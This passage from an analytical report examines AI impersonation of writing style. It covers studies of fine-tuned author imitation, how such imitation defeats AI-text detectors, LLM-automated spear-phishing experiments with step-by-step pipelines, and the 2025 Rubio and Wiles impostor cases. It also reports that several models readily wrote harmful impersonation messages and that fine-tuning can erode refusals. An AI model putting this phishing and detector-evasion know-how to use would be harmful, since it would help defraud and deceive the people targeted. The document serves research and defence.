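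An impersonator with enough messages may not need fine-tuning. The system in *Who are you?* used only prompting and a search through ten years of one researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues who chatted with both the researcher and the system picked the system as the real person in 7 of 20 rounds. In 10 other rounds, the system competed against a friend pretending to be the researcher, and won 7. With so few rounds, both results could be due to chance.

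### Imitations of published authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on a much larger scale. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each.

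The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw one human and one AI passage without labels. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it. In a separate task, they chose the better-written passage.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. Here, that means the odds that a reader chose the AI passage, divided by the odds that a reader chose the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI passage:

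odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p] = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²

For expert readers judging the style of the fine-tuned models, the ratio of 8.16 corresponds to 74 per cent of choices, a smaller majority than the ratio might suggest. The table gives the equivalent percentage for every ratio.

| Readers and question | Chose AI over human: prompted | Chose AI over human: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
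| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning made a large difference for nearly every author, and readers preferred the AI's style for 29 of the 30. It cost $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. These figures exclude the human work of turning those words into a book.

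The human passages were also imitations. The result shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate Atwood better than a talented young writer can, but not whether Atwood's editor would believe she had written the passage. The researchers also used only one generated passage per author, and replaced it if it copied the author's text or left out part of the outline. They then had GPT-4o correct any mistakes. Some general readers may have chosen the passage they liked more rather than the one closer in style. Using interviews and written comments from the same project, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) that lay judges mostly explained their preferences by flow and clarity, while experts discussed features such as narrative voice and syntax.

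These results probably do not carry over to the accounts clerk in Leeds. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount of training text and the readers' preferences, but even the author with the least text had published two books. At the typical length they give, two books come to at least 100,000 words, while 75 emails of the length Panza usually generates come to perhaps 6,000. GPT-4o had probably also learned something about these authors in its original training. And the readers had one original passage to compare, whereas the clerk's colleagues may remember years of her emails. However, an email asking someone to pay an invoice is much easier to write than literary fiction. For private people, the 44 per cent in Shi and colleagues' chats is a better guide than the 74 or 80 per cent here.

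### Whether detectors notice

Iofinova and colleagues did not test any detectors. They reasoned that fine-tuning moves a model's writing away from the patterns that detectors look for, and that many emails and tweets are too short to analyse. In a revised abstract, they added that people such as students could use a model to imitate their own style and escape detection.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' results strongly support the first point. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human passages. GPTZero flagged 91 per cent of the prompted passages and 0 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models used fewer of the clichés typical of AI writing, which may partly explain the difference.

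Other detectors can do worse than guessing on these imitations. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on the works of seven classic authors, such as Jane Austen and Charles Dickens, and tested seven detectors on the results. They measured how often a detector rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The detectors averaged between 68 and 87 per cent on ordinary AI text, depending on the model that wrote it, but between 32 and 49 per cent on the imitations. One scored as low as 9 per cent, which means it nearly always rated the human text as more machine-like. Their explanation is that AI text is normally plainer than human text, but a model trained on Austen can exaggerate the features that make her writing literary. A detector that relies on those features then mistakes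 Austen's own writing for AI text. A different detector did worse than guessing on ordinary AI text but better on the imitations.

Detectors had mixed results on imitations of less famous people. When Gao and colleagues prompted models to imitate ordinary bloggers, the detectors' average ranged from 40 per cent for GPT-4o to 84 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tested the styles of groups and social-media platforms rather than individuals. Detectors caught 72 per cent of the well-adapted texts and 80 per cent of the others. None of these studies tested a detector on emails from a model fine-tuned on a private person's mailbox, the case that worries Iofinova and colleagues most.

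Zeng and Nini, and Gupta and Ishihara, tested authorship verification only against imitations produced by prompting, so their reassuring results may not hold for fine-tuned models. *HyperStyler* (2026), which presents a method for imitating a style from a few examples, warns that impersonators could misuse the method and that detection will need to take authorship into account.

### What model providers can control

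A company that runs a model on its own servers can forbid impersonation in its usage policy and close the accounts of people who break the rule. It can also train the model to refuse suspicious requests and check the texts that customers upload for fine-tuning. These measures are difficult to apply because a request to impersonate someone often looks like an ordinary request for help with writing.

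Iofinova and colleagues tested five models with four potentially harmful requests. ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Phi wrote all four messages, although ChatGPT prompted the user to confirm one. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku showed meaningful safeguards. It did not fully comply with requests for an angry resignation letter and a confession of stealing from a friend. It also flagged as phishing a plea for $200 through an unfamiliar payment site, but still wrote a version requesting a bank transfer.

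These models are now old, and the requests did not ask for anyone's style. The test also shows why refusals are an imprecise defence. Many people have good reason to write an angry resignation letter, which becomes harmful only if somebody else sends it, and the model cannot detect that. Refusals can also be inconsistent. Shi and colleagues found that many models declined direct requests to deceive someone for money, but all the models they tested eventually took part in such a scenario.

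Checking the uploads has the same problem, because a file of a woman's emails looks the same whether she or her ex-husband uploads it. The provider could ask for proof of consent, though this would burden honest customers. In 2025, customers could evidently imitate even famous people openly. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned their 30 models through OpenAI's service, and each training example named the author whose style the model should copy.

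These controls don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model. The parameters are on that person's own computer, so the company that released them cannot see the training texts or the requests, and cannot take the model back. A licence can prohibit impersonation, but the company is unlikely to learn of a breach. Built-in refusals may not last either, because fine-tuning changes the parameters they depend on. Iofinova and colleagues note that someone could weaken them by accident when training a model on a person's emails.

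They accept that nobody can lock down the open models already in circulation, and their technical proposals mostly concern future ones:

- Hugging Face, a website that distributes models, lets publishers require registration or approval before a download. It should automatically apply the same rule to modified copies.
- Distributors could slightly alter the parameters of each downloaded copy, so that investigators could trace an unauthorised copy to its source.
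- Developers should do more safety training, and researchers should find better ways to measure how convincing an imitation is.

Registration might deter a jealous acquaintance, but a professional fraudster could give a false name. The altered parameters would help only if investigators obtained the model, and a victim usually has only an email. Iofinova and colleagues also support cryptographic signatures, which let a recipient check that a message came from the holder of a particular digital key. Signatures do not depend on style, but few people use them, and a former partner with access to the victim's phone might be able to sign messages.

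### Uses that a ban would hit

Panza is a good example of what people would lose if such models were banned. Six people trained it on their own emails and rated the usefulness of what it wrote from 1 to 3. The better of two versions averaged 2.65, compared with 2.10 for a model that was not trained on their emails but could look them up. Panza can run entirely on the user's own computer, so users don't have to give a technology company access to their email. A ban on fine-tuning open-weight models would remove that private option and leave people who want such help dependent on the companies' services.

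Shi and colleagues suggest other uses in security testing, education and therapy, and *Who are you?* describes how grandchildren might ask a model of a dead grandparent for advice. Even these uses can raise questions of consent, because a person's message archive also contains messages from other people.

Iofinova and colleagues consider the technology a great gain for usability and privacy, and do not call for a ban. They agree that more research is needed on whether imitating a person's style makes fraud worse, but argue that the threat is credible enough to act on now, and that the person whose style a fraudster imitates is also a victim. This is a reasonable case for inexpensive precautions but a weak one for a ban, which would certainly harm honest users and would do little about the copies of the technology that fraudsters already have.

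## A phishing experiment with 7,700 recipients at a university

The largest field experiment on phishing emails personalised by language models took place at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), sent test emails to 7,741 of its employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. The emails differed in how much information about the recipient they contained, but none imitated the writing of anyone the recipient knew.

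### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with only the employees' email addresses. A web search found public information about 4,010 of them. For most of these people, a set of small open-weight models then did the work in three stages:

1. One model read the first five search results for each address and picked out facts about the person.
2. Another model turned the facts into a profile.
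3. A third chose a suitable sender from a list of invented outsiders, such as a conference organiser, and a version of the same model wrote an email from that sender with a link.

The models chose the topics themselves and mostly settled on university matters such as conferences, seminars and collaborations.

The experiment had four conditions. The models' personalised emails went to 3,310 people. Another 100, drawn at random from those with public information, received emails written by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The remaining employees received one of two generic emails. One was a password reset for the university's file-sharing service, based on a template from earlier training. The other, written by GPT-4o, was an invitation to a survey on internal communication.

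The emails were part of the university's compulsory training on phishing. The administration and the elected staff council approved the training, and data protection officers approved the research. Neither the university nor the researchers' own institute had an ethics review board, as is common in Europe. The employees did not give consent and could not opt out, but they received a warning a week before the first emails, with advice to delete anything suspicious. Anyone who clicked saw a page that explained the exercise. The researchers checked the personalised emails beforehand, removed four, and recorded clicks anonymously so that no manager could punish anyone.

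The researchers argue that the employees would have received generic test emails anyway. That argument justifies deceiving them better than it justifies profiling them, because ordinary training doesn't involve collecting facts about thousands of people from the web.

### How many people clicked

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
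| Generic, by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0 per cent for the models' personalised emails, based on all 3,310 emails sent. Their other rates exclude undelivered emails, and on that basis the figure is 10.4 per cent. The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9 per cent.

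BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from a Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, puts the click rate of the AI's personalised emails at 2.4 times that of generic ones. The paper gives 2.74, but its totals produce that number only if emails personalised by hand are included. In the paper, 2.4 is the advantage of the hand-written personalised emails over the automated ones. The press release also opens with an email that seems to come from a colleague and has a "familiar tone", which the experiment did not test.

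Both ratios probably overstate the effect of personalisation. Most recipients of the generic emails were people about whom the search had found nothing, and they may differ from the others in many ways. For example, some of their accounts may have been inactive. A fairer comparison uses the people who had public information but received a generic email. Of these 547 people, 32 clicked, or 5.9 per cent. The models' personalised emails did slightly less than twice as well. This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of personal facts from that of subject matter, since an invitation to a conference may be more tempting than a password reset.

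The hand-written emails clearly did best, although one researcher wrote them all and only 99 people received them. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be from 17 to 34 per cent. The researcher had the same public information and invented senders as the models, so the advantage probably came from choosing better facts and writing better. Imitation can't explain it, because an invented conference organiser has no writing habits to copy.

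Better models could exceed the human result, which Czybik and colleagues treat as an upper bound. That result came from seven minutes of a person's work, and the models in the experiment were small even by the standards of the time.

Automation was much cheaper. The searches cost $20, and about 50 hours on a rented graphics card would cost about $100, which comes to $0.03 for each of 4,010 emails. At a click rate of 10 per cent, that is about $0.30 per click. These figures exclude the work of building the system. The experiment ended at the click, so it did not measure how many clicks would have led to a stolen password.

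### Why people with less public information clicked more

The researchers split the people with public information into three similarly sized groups by profile length. The table compares their clicks on the models' personalised emails with similar people's clicks on the two generic emails.

| Profile | Personalised by models | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
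| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Personalised emails worked about twice as well as generic ones on people with short or medium profiles, but hardly any better on people with long profiles.

Czybik and colleagues think the models handled the extra material badly. A model given only a few facts tended to repeat them, so the email stayed close to something true about the recipient. When it had many facts, it paraphrased them and its paraphrases strayed from the originals. For example, a technician who appears online only on a page about a soil laboratory might get an email about soil, while a professor with thirty projects might get one about "interdisciplinary innovation".

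Their measurements support this only weakly. They compared the 15 most frequent words in each profile with those in the email and scored the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The score was 0.1 or lower for 70 per cent of people with long profiles, 62 per cent with medium ones and 65 per cent with short ones. The typical email reused 17 per cent of the words in a long profile and 18 per cent in a shorter one. Differences this small seem unlikely to halve the click rate.

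Another possibility is that many people with long profiles are senior academics, who recognise dubious conference invitations because they receive so many. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as the other groups, so they do not seem more cautious in general. But those emails were about a password and a survey, which would not have raised the same suspicion.

### Why volunteers clicked more than employees

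Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), found far higher rates among 101 volunteers, whom they recruited mainly through flyers and email lists at universities. They divided the volunteers at random into four groups of about 25:

- 12 per cent clicked on a control email adapted from real spam;
- 54 per cent clicked on an email by human experts;
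- 54 per cent clicked on emails that an AI tool had researched and written by itself;
- 56 per cent clicked on emails from the same tool after a person had checked and sometimes corrected them.

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference from Braunschweig. The volunteers had signed up to receive what the researchers called "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so they expected emails that matched their interests, whereas the German employees expected phishing. The volunteers had also supplied their affiliation and field, which helped the tool find the right person. The tool produced an accurate and sufficient profile in 88 per cent of cases. Even the control email exceeded the researchers' prediction of less than 5 per cent.

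Better writing may explain some of the remaining difference, because the tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model than those in the German experiment. A better model would also fit the larger gap between personalised and control emails, but the groups are too small to show how much the model mattered. With 24 people, a click rate of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 72 per cent.

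The experts sent everyone in the group the same email, changing only the recipient's name. In it, a supposed researcher at a leading university offered places in an interdisciplinary project. This email did as well as the ones based on research on each recipient. An offer that suits the whole audience may therefore work as well as personal facts, at least when the audience consists of students and researchers.

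However, a formatting mistake may have affected this result. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link extended through the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The difference could be due to chance, but it makes the 54 per cent figure for human experts hard to rely on.

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 381 emails for suspiciousness. It caught 97.25 per cent of the 363 phishing emails, including all the AI-written ones, and flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails. With so few legitimate emails in the test, the false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 15 per cent. False positives matter because most email is genuine. If 1 per cent of messages are phishing, a false positive rate of 5 per cent would produce about five false alarms for every phishing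 email caught. GPT-4o did much worse than Claude, catching only 15 per cent of the AI-written emails from the experiment.

Claude often gave the sender's details as its reason for suspicion, and the volunteers mentioned the sender more than anything else when they explained their doubts.

### Emails in a supervisor's name

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that shows how much a trusted sender can matter. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, usually through an account that the attacker has taken over. The researchers worked with the security team of a large public university, which was already sending test emails to staff. The team simulated three kinds of internal message and sent one to each of 9,129 employees. A communications professional wrote one version of each message, and GPT-4 wrote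 the other.

| Apparent sender and topic | Clicked: human version | Clicked: GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, on professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| An official university address, on glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| An unknown employee, with a job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The supervisor emails got more than four times as many clicks as the job offers, although both writers had produced a generic message from a boss without trying to imitate any particular supervisor. The supervisor's name may not explain the whole gap, because the emails also differed in topic and some recipients had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day.

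Of the emails in these experiments, the two versions of the supervisor email come closest to testing the effect of style. The researchers adjusted the human version to match GPT-4's in subject, urgency and amount of personal detail, but kept the writing style of each. Recipients clicked on the two versions almost equally often. With about 1,500 people in each group, a true difference of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. This suggests that wording matters little when a request seems to come from a supervisor. But neither version was in the supervisor's own style, so a good imitation might have done better than both.

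Of the 463 people who entered data on the linked page, 34 filled in a questionnaire. They agreed strongly that the internal address had made them trust the email, with an average of 4.77 out of 5. Confidence in the sender's identity averaged 4.51, relevance 4.35 and urgency only 3.43. Several also said they had checked the wording, mostly for typos and other errors, which a model can easily avoid without examples of the supervisor's writing.

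### When personal details help and when they backfire

The field experiments compared personalised emails with generic ones. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, instead varied the amount of detail. They recruited 180 American workers, who provided facts about their jobs and then rated emails that GPT-4o wrote from those facts. Each person saw two emails at each of four levels, which produced 1,436 usable ratings. Every level kept the details of the one before and added more:

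| Level | Detail added | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | A coworker's first name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each level raised convincingness by 2.4 points and the odds that someone would choose to open the link by 28 per cent. For a worker with a 33 per cent chance of opening it, one more level raises that chance to 39 per cent. The clearest difference in both measures was between the first and fourth levels.

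Among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37 per cent at the first level to 28 per cent at the fourth, while the share who would just delete it rose. If employees did the same at work, security staff would hear least about the most personal attacks.

The participants knew that every email was a simulation, and none arrived in their inboxes, so the percentages don't indicate how many would click at work. The comparison between the four levels is more useful because the same people judged all of them.

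Participants' explanations show why extra facts can backfire. Of 329 comments about personal relevance, 109 described it as a reason for doubt. One participant received a reminder about lesson plans and wrote, "I don't do lesson plans". Another had never heard of the events team that the email mentioned. A fraudster who adds such facts risks getting them wrong, while a generic email avoids that risk. Some accurate emails failed because recipients expected the message through a different channel. One participant would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams, and another expected an invitation to coffee to come by phone or text.

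Participants mentioned the tone, clarity and formatting of the emails in 46 per cent of their explanations, as often as they mentioned personal relevance. These comments were slightly more often negative than positive. A casual tone helped in an office where people write casually, while "Cheers", flattery and stock phrases put others off. One person found a greeting "way too white collar" for the people they dealt with. These readers compared the message with how people at their workplace usually write, rather than with the habits of one known sender.

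They could hardly have done otherwise, because no email claimed to come from the coworker they had named. In 300 emails, somebody else mentioned that coworker. Francia and colleagues sort the emails by "impersonation style", which refers to who the apparent sender was and whether the text mentioned the coworker, not to writing style. Emails that mentioned the coworker scored highest, with 47 per cent of participants willing to open the link. But these emails all belonged to the fourth level, so the shared project may have contributed as much as the name.

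### An experiment that would isolate style

Personalisation and a trusted sender both seem to make phishing more effective. Ratings of 35 AI-written emails in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) fit this pattern. Readers were less suspicious of emails they considered more personalised (a correlation of −0.49) and of those whose sender they found more credible (−0.44). None of this shows how much it helps to write like the supposed sender.

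Much phishing has little to do with imitating an individual's writing style. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), 63.5 per cent of the phishing emails examined posed as companies and 4.1 per cent as government bodies, while the text of the other 32.3 per cent impersonated nobody. A bank has standard phrases and a layout, but no personal writing style. People interviewed for *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) said they trusted emails whose writing style, icons or layout seemed familiar. One trusted a fake email because it looked like real ones from the university's human resources department.

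Personal style could matter more in fraud that uses the name of an executive or colleague. Reports of such fraud cannot measure its effect, because the criminals don't send half their victims a version in a different style. An experimenter could do this with supervisors who agreed to lend their names and old emails. Each employee would receive one message from their supervisor's real address, with the same request and the same facts, in a version chosen at random:

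- a close imitation of the supervisor's style;
- a neutral, professional style;
- an equally close imitation of a different supervisor.

The neutral version would show whether imitation adds anything to ordinary competent writing. The version in the other supervisor's style would show whether a mismatch deters people. A fourth group could receive a message that the supervisor really wrote, to show how many people click on a genuine request. Adding or removing personal facts independently of style would show whether the two reinforce each other.

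People who know the supervisors should first confirm that the imitations are recognisable. Otherwise, finding no difference might only mean that the imitations were bad. The experiment would also need many supervisors and many texts, so that one unlucky phrase could not determine the result. Besides clicks, researchers should count how many employees reported the message or contacted the supervisor to check.

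It would have to be large. Suppose that 21.5 per cent of people click on the neutral version, as they did on the supervisor emails in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, and that imitation raises this to 26.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, each version needs about this many recipients:

7.84 × (0.215 × 0.785 + 0.265 × 0.735) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,140

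The number 7.84 comes from the two chosen percentages, and 0.05 is the difference to be detected. Detecting a difference of only two percentage points would require about 6,800 recipients per version. Employees who share a supervisor may also react alike, which would increase the number of recipients needed. Still, the supervisor emails at the American university went to 3,031 people, enough to compare two versions if the effect were at least five points.

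No published experiment appears to have done this. The chat experiments by Shi and colleagues and in *Who are you?* come close, but their participants received no phishing link. In a related early study, *Scaling and Effectiveness of Email Masquerade Attacks* (2017), Baki, Verma and colleagues used the text-generation software of the time to write emails that posed as someone else, and planted clues in them to learn which parts readers paid attention to. Francia and colleagues call for an experiment that varies the sender and the amount of personal detail independently, but it would not test style.

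Consent may be a bigger obstacle than sample size. Supervisors would have to let researchers deceive their staff with messages that convincingly imitate the supervisors' writing style, and employees who found out might hesitate over the next genuine request.

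## The false Marco Rubio messages of 2025

None of those phishing experiments imitated the writing of a real, named person. According to many press reports, someone did that in June 2025, in messages sent in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. There is fairly good evidence that the sender copied Rubio's voice, but only weak evidence that they copied his writing style.

### The account, the voicemails and the cable

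In mid-June 2025 an unknown person opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. Signal users choose their own display names, and this one was not Rubio's real email address, though it resembled one from the State Department, the US foreign ministry. The person then contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text message inviting them to talk on the app.

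The State Department described these events on 3 July in a cable, an official message to its embassies and consulates. Several news organisations obtained copies, and CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* has some of the longest quotations. The department thought the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts". The cable also mentioned emails in the names of other State Department staff, according to Hudson and Natanson's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*, the Washington Post story that first made the case public.

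### Who said that the messages copied his style

Hudson and Natanson wrote that the messages "mimic Mr Rubio's voice and writing style" with the help of AI software. They attributed this jointly to an unnamed senior US official and the cable, so a reader can't tell which source the detail about style came from. Lubin attributed it to the official alone in *Fake AI voice impersonating Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacts foreign ministers*, an article for The Independent.

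The published parts of the cable fit Lubin's version better. Both CBS News and the Reuters report in KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* quote the phrase "AI-generated text and voice messages", and neither quotes anything about style. A text can be AI-generated without sounding like Rubio, and in the tests of prompted models, the output more often sounded like the model. An unpublished passage of the cable may contain more, but from what is public, the claim about style could rest on one anonymous official.

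Other reports repeated the claim about writing style less carefully. In *An AI imposter is pretending to be Marco Rubio* (2025), an NPR radio interview on Connecticut Public's site, the host said that the software mimicked Rubio's voice and writing style. Her guest, Hudson, talked about the account name, the messages and how little audio is needed to clone a voice, but not about style. eWeek's *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat* says that "AI voice generator technology" copied his "tone and writing style". A voice generator of this kind reads out whatever the user types, so it can't have supplied the writing style.

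On 14 July Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, quoted the claim from a trade website in a letter to Rubio (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). He asked the State Department to describe the content of the messages by 1 August. No answer seems to have become public.

### What the texts contained and whether anyone believed them

Officials declined to discuss the contents of the messages with Hudson and Natanson. The only text anyone has described is the invitation to talk on Signal, and a message like that can show hardly any personal style. Other messages may have been longer.

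It is also unclear whether the messages fooled anybody. One official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to WBHM's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*, an Associated Press report. Hudson and Natanson could not establish whether any of the five had replied. The two accounts are compatible if "unsuccessful" means that nobody gave anything away. eWeek reports that some recipients at first believed the messages, but it names no source, and the Post's story does not include this claim. Officials have some reason to play down an embarrassing incident, so their word isn't conclusive, but there is no good evidence that the impostor succeeded.

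Rubio said on 10 July, during a visit to Malaysia, that foreign ministers had called the State Department within days of his taking office in January, "asking if I had just texted them". This suggests that there had been earlier attempts and that some ministers had checked by another route. Psaledakis, in *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators*, quotes him as blaming the ease of copying a voice from a recording, but Rubio did not mention writing style.

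Rubio also said that he generally communicates with his counterparts through official channels. If so, most foreign ministers would have had few or no genuine texts from him, and could not have recognised his texting style even in a perfect copy. Hudson pointed out on NPR that Signal was a plausible place to hear from him. The administration's use of the app had been public knowledge since March 2025, when the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which senior officials, including Rubio, were discussing air strikes on Yemen.

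### Where style could matter in the wider scheme

The Rubio messages resembled a scheme that the FBI had described in a public notice in May 2025, as the State Department noted in its cable. The FBI warned that since April people had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, often to other current or former officials. A second FBI notice in December, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), dated the activity back to at least 2023 and added officials' relatives and personal acquaintances to the list of targets. Nobody has publicly shown that the same people were responsible for the Rubio messages.

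According to the December notice, the scheme usually goes like this:

1. The target receives a text in the official's name, and the two briefly discuss a subject that the target knows well.
2. Almost immediately, the sender asks to move to an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. The FBI's example of a first message simply proposes a Signal call and gives a number.
3. The conversation continues there. The sender may ask about trade negotiations, offer a meeting with the president or mention a possible seat on a company's board.
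4. The sender asks for something: a copy of a passport, a transfer of money abroad, an introduction to somebody the target knows, or an authentication code that lets the sender copy the target's contact list.

The first step relies mainly on the official's name and the choice of subject, which is personalisation rather than style imitation. The move to another app then gives the target an innocent explanation for an unfamiliar account. In the version the FBI described in May, the move could itself be the attack, because the link to the new platform was malicious. A target who clicked it might lose an account after reading only a sentence or two of the impostor's writing.

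A fake voicemail also imitates the person's voice. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hudson and Natanson that 15 to 20 seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. He thought voicemails were particularly effective because they are not interactive, so the target cannot test the impostor with a question. The impostor still has to write the script, and odd phrasing can reveal the fake. The FBI advises people to listen for tone and word choice in calls and voice messages, but does not give this advice about texts.

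Writing style is most likely to matter in the third step, if the conversation takes place in text. By then the target may have read a dozen messages, and a target who has exchanged texts with the official before can compare them with what the official usually sends. In the fourth step, the request itself becomes a reason for suspicion, and an authentic style may do little to reduce that suspicion if a secretary of state appears to be asking for a copy of somebody's passport.

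An impostor would also need suitable writing samples. Rubio's speeches and public statements are easy to find but are a poor guide to how he texts a colleague. Private messages would be much better, and some attacks could provide them. The cable described a separate campaign that began in April 2025 against the Gmail accounts of think-tank scholars, activists, journalists and former State Department officials. The attackers invited their targets to a meeting and tried to get them to link an application to their accounts, which would almost certainly have given the attackers lasting access to the accounts' contents.

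The April attackers posed as a State Department official who did not exist, so they did not need such samples. They copied the department's logos and used a fake state.gov address, and the department said they had "extensive knowledge" of its naming conventions and internal documents. They imitated the way an institution presents itself, much as phishers do when they pose as a bank.

### The false Susie Wiles

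The clearest evidence about style comes from a different case, in which someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, texted and phoned senators, governors and business executives in the spring of 2025. According to Salon (2025), Wiles told colleagues that somebody had hacked the contacts on her personal phone, which would explain how the impostor knew whom to approach. Some of those who took the calls heard a voice like hers.

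Townhall quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of what happened next. Some recipients at first took the requests for official ones, including a lawmaker whom the impostor asked for a list of people the president could pardon. Several things then made them suspicious:

- the impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer herself;
- in one case, the impostor asked for a transfer of cash;
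- in many cases, the grammar was broken and the messages were more formal than hers usually are;
- the calls and texts did not come from her number.

Here writing style worked against the impostor. Many of the recipients evidently knew how Wiles writes, and the messages did not match. It is hard to say how much this helped expose the impostor, because there was also an unfamiliar number, strange questions and a request for money. The poor imitation still worked for a while, since the lawmaker had already accepted the request about pardons as genuine before the mismatch had any effect.

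The excessive formality resembles the polished replies that made prompted models identifiable in the chat experiment by Shi and colleagues. However, language models do not typically produce broken grammar, so a person may well have written at least some of the texts. The Journal's sources suspected AI only in the voice.

### What has become known since

Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the Rubio messages. The FBI told the White House it did not believe a foreign nation was involved in the Wiles case, according to the Journal's report, quoted by Crooks and Liars (2025). Krishnamoorthi wrote that he had no information pointing to a foreign state in the Rubio case. Security companies attributed the April campaign against Gmail accounts to a group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service, but the State Department treated it as unrelated. In August 2026 the Associated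 Press referred to the Rubio case in *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026) without mentioning a suspect or arrest.

Similar warnings have continued, mostly about other methods. In June 2026 the FBI warned that Russian intelligence officers were trying to steal the backup recovery keys of Signal accounts (Muncaster, 2026, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*). A month later it warned about AI-generated videos of its senior officials that sent fraud victims to a fake version of its complaints website (SC Media, 2026, *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online*). Before the midterm elections in November, it warned about scammers who cloned candidates' voices (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

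Most fraud in the government's name is cruder than the false Rubio messages. The FBI received more than 32,000 complaints about such fraud in 2025, with losses of nearly $800 million, according to Nickel in *Scammers are raking in millions by impersonating U.S. government officials*. Scammers usually pose as an authority and frighten people into handing over their bank details, and the victims do not know how the supposed official writes.

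The later case most like Rubio's came to light on 17 August 2026. Andy Burnham, who had been British prime minister for less than a month, had exchanged texts with someone he took for Wiles. He soon grew suspicious and reported it to the security authorities, according to a government official cited in the New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026). The official described the texts as few and insignificant but would not give details. The British embassy feared that somebody had hacked Wiles's phone again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK Prime Minister Burnham messaged someone posing as top Donald Trump aide*. The White House denied that the incident was connected to a hack of her devices, the Associated Press reported in *PM reportedly exchanged messages with White House impostor* (2026).

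Burnham was briefly deceived, but no one has established that any of the five people in the Rubio case were. It is not known what first convinced him or what then made him suspicious. He had been in office for less than a month and had probably seen few genuine texts from Wiles, so the impostor may not have needed to write like her. Earlier hoaxers succeeded without today's AI tools. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, spent 18 minutes on the phone with a man who claimed to be the prime minister of Armenia.

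## Scam emails in the names of executives, authors and editors

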